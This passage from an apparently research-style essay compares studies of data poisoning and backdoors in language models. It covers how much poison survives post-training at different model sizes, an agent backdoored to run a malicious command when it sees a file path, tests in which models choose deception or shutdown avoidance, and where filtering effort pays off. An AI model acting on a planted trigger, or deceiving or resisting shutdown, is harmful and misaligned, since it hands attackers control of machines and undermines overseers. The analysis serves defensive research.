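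Pass@32 does not create the upward trend either, because the single-try rate for the file path rose even more. It rose about seventyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while Pass@32 rose sevenfold. Comparing the probabilities of prepared answers doesn't automatically produce a downward trend. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison and found that preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size.

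The objective is a plausible alternative explanation, because clean data hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, whereas ordinary chat data includes plenty of product advice. But backdoors can also fade more in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted backdoors by fine-tuning and then fine-tuned again on clean data meant to remove them. For one kind of backdoor, persistence was up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion.

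The content of post-training fits more of these results. The clean data in that experiment was meant to remove the backdoor, as was the data that nearly erased the language switch from Souly and colleagues' open model. Graf and colleagues' chat data probably taught their models to answer comparisons more evenly. The agents' training taught them to write commands but probably contained few or no examples of the right response to a trigger.

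*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with evidence from a different kind of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the data. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the favourable documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. However, post-training made the models' choices worse in some cases. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data used in post-training, which mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the kinds of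 situations they tested.

However, post-training reversed the effect of the unfavourable documents. Before post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action 51% of the time, against 45% for the ordinary model. After it, that model chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. They could do only one run of each kind, so chance may also have contributed.

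If the content of post-training is the main factor, both effects of size could have the same cause. Larger models may learn more from both pretraining and post-training. They would then learn a correction more thoroughly when the clean data contains one, and retain a planted rule more firmly when it doesn't. Giving the brand-poisoned models the agents' post-training and the agents the chat data would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

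### Where to spend detection effort

Checking the fine-tuning set carefully does not make up for weak filtering of the pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues used only clean data after pretraining, so even a perfect detector would have found nothing in that data, and their largest agent would still have issued the malicious command half the time when it saw the file path. The fine-tuning set is still worth checking, because poison can enter there too.

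In the pretraining corpus, text that could teach an agent to run a command deserves more filtering effort than text that promotes a brand. The command backdoor survived post-training, and one success can give an attacker control of a machine. Filtering may also work better against it. In the single runs with the rare string, cutting the poison tenfold reduced Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter with 90% recall would make the same cut, so by that measure it would be well worth having, although it would not remove the backdoor completely.

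Post-training may work better against poison that plants brand preferences or false claims. Balanced comparisons and correct answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as vaccines, should be fairly easy to add to a fine-tuning set. This works only for subjects the developer thinks of, and the evidence that such preferences fade comes from small models.

Data used late in pretraining probably deserves closer screening than the rest. Tice and colleagues found that adding favourable documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well, after post-training, as spreading ten times as many throughout (15.2% bad choices compared with 13.2%). Poison may behave the same way, though Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison added then persists. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 is about one sixtieth the size of its pretraining mix, so a developer could screen it with a judge about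 sixty times as large for the same computation.

All of these models are far smaller than the ones companies now deploy, and their post-training was much simpler. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers find out what happens at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates. A developer that did this would learn how much poison survives its post-training, and could use the planted documents to measure the recall of its filters.
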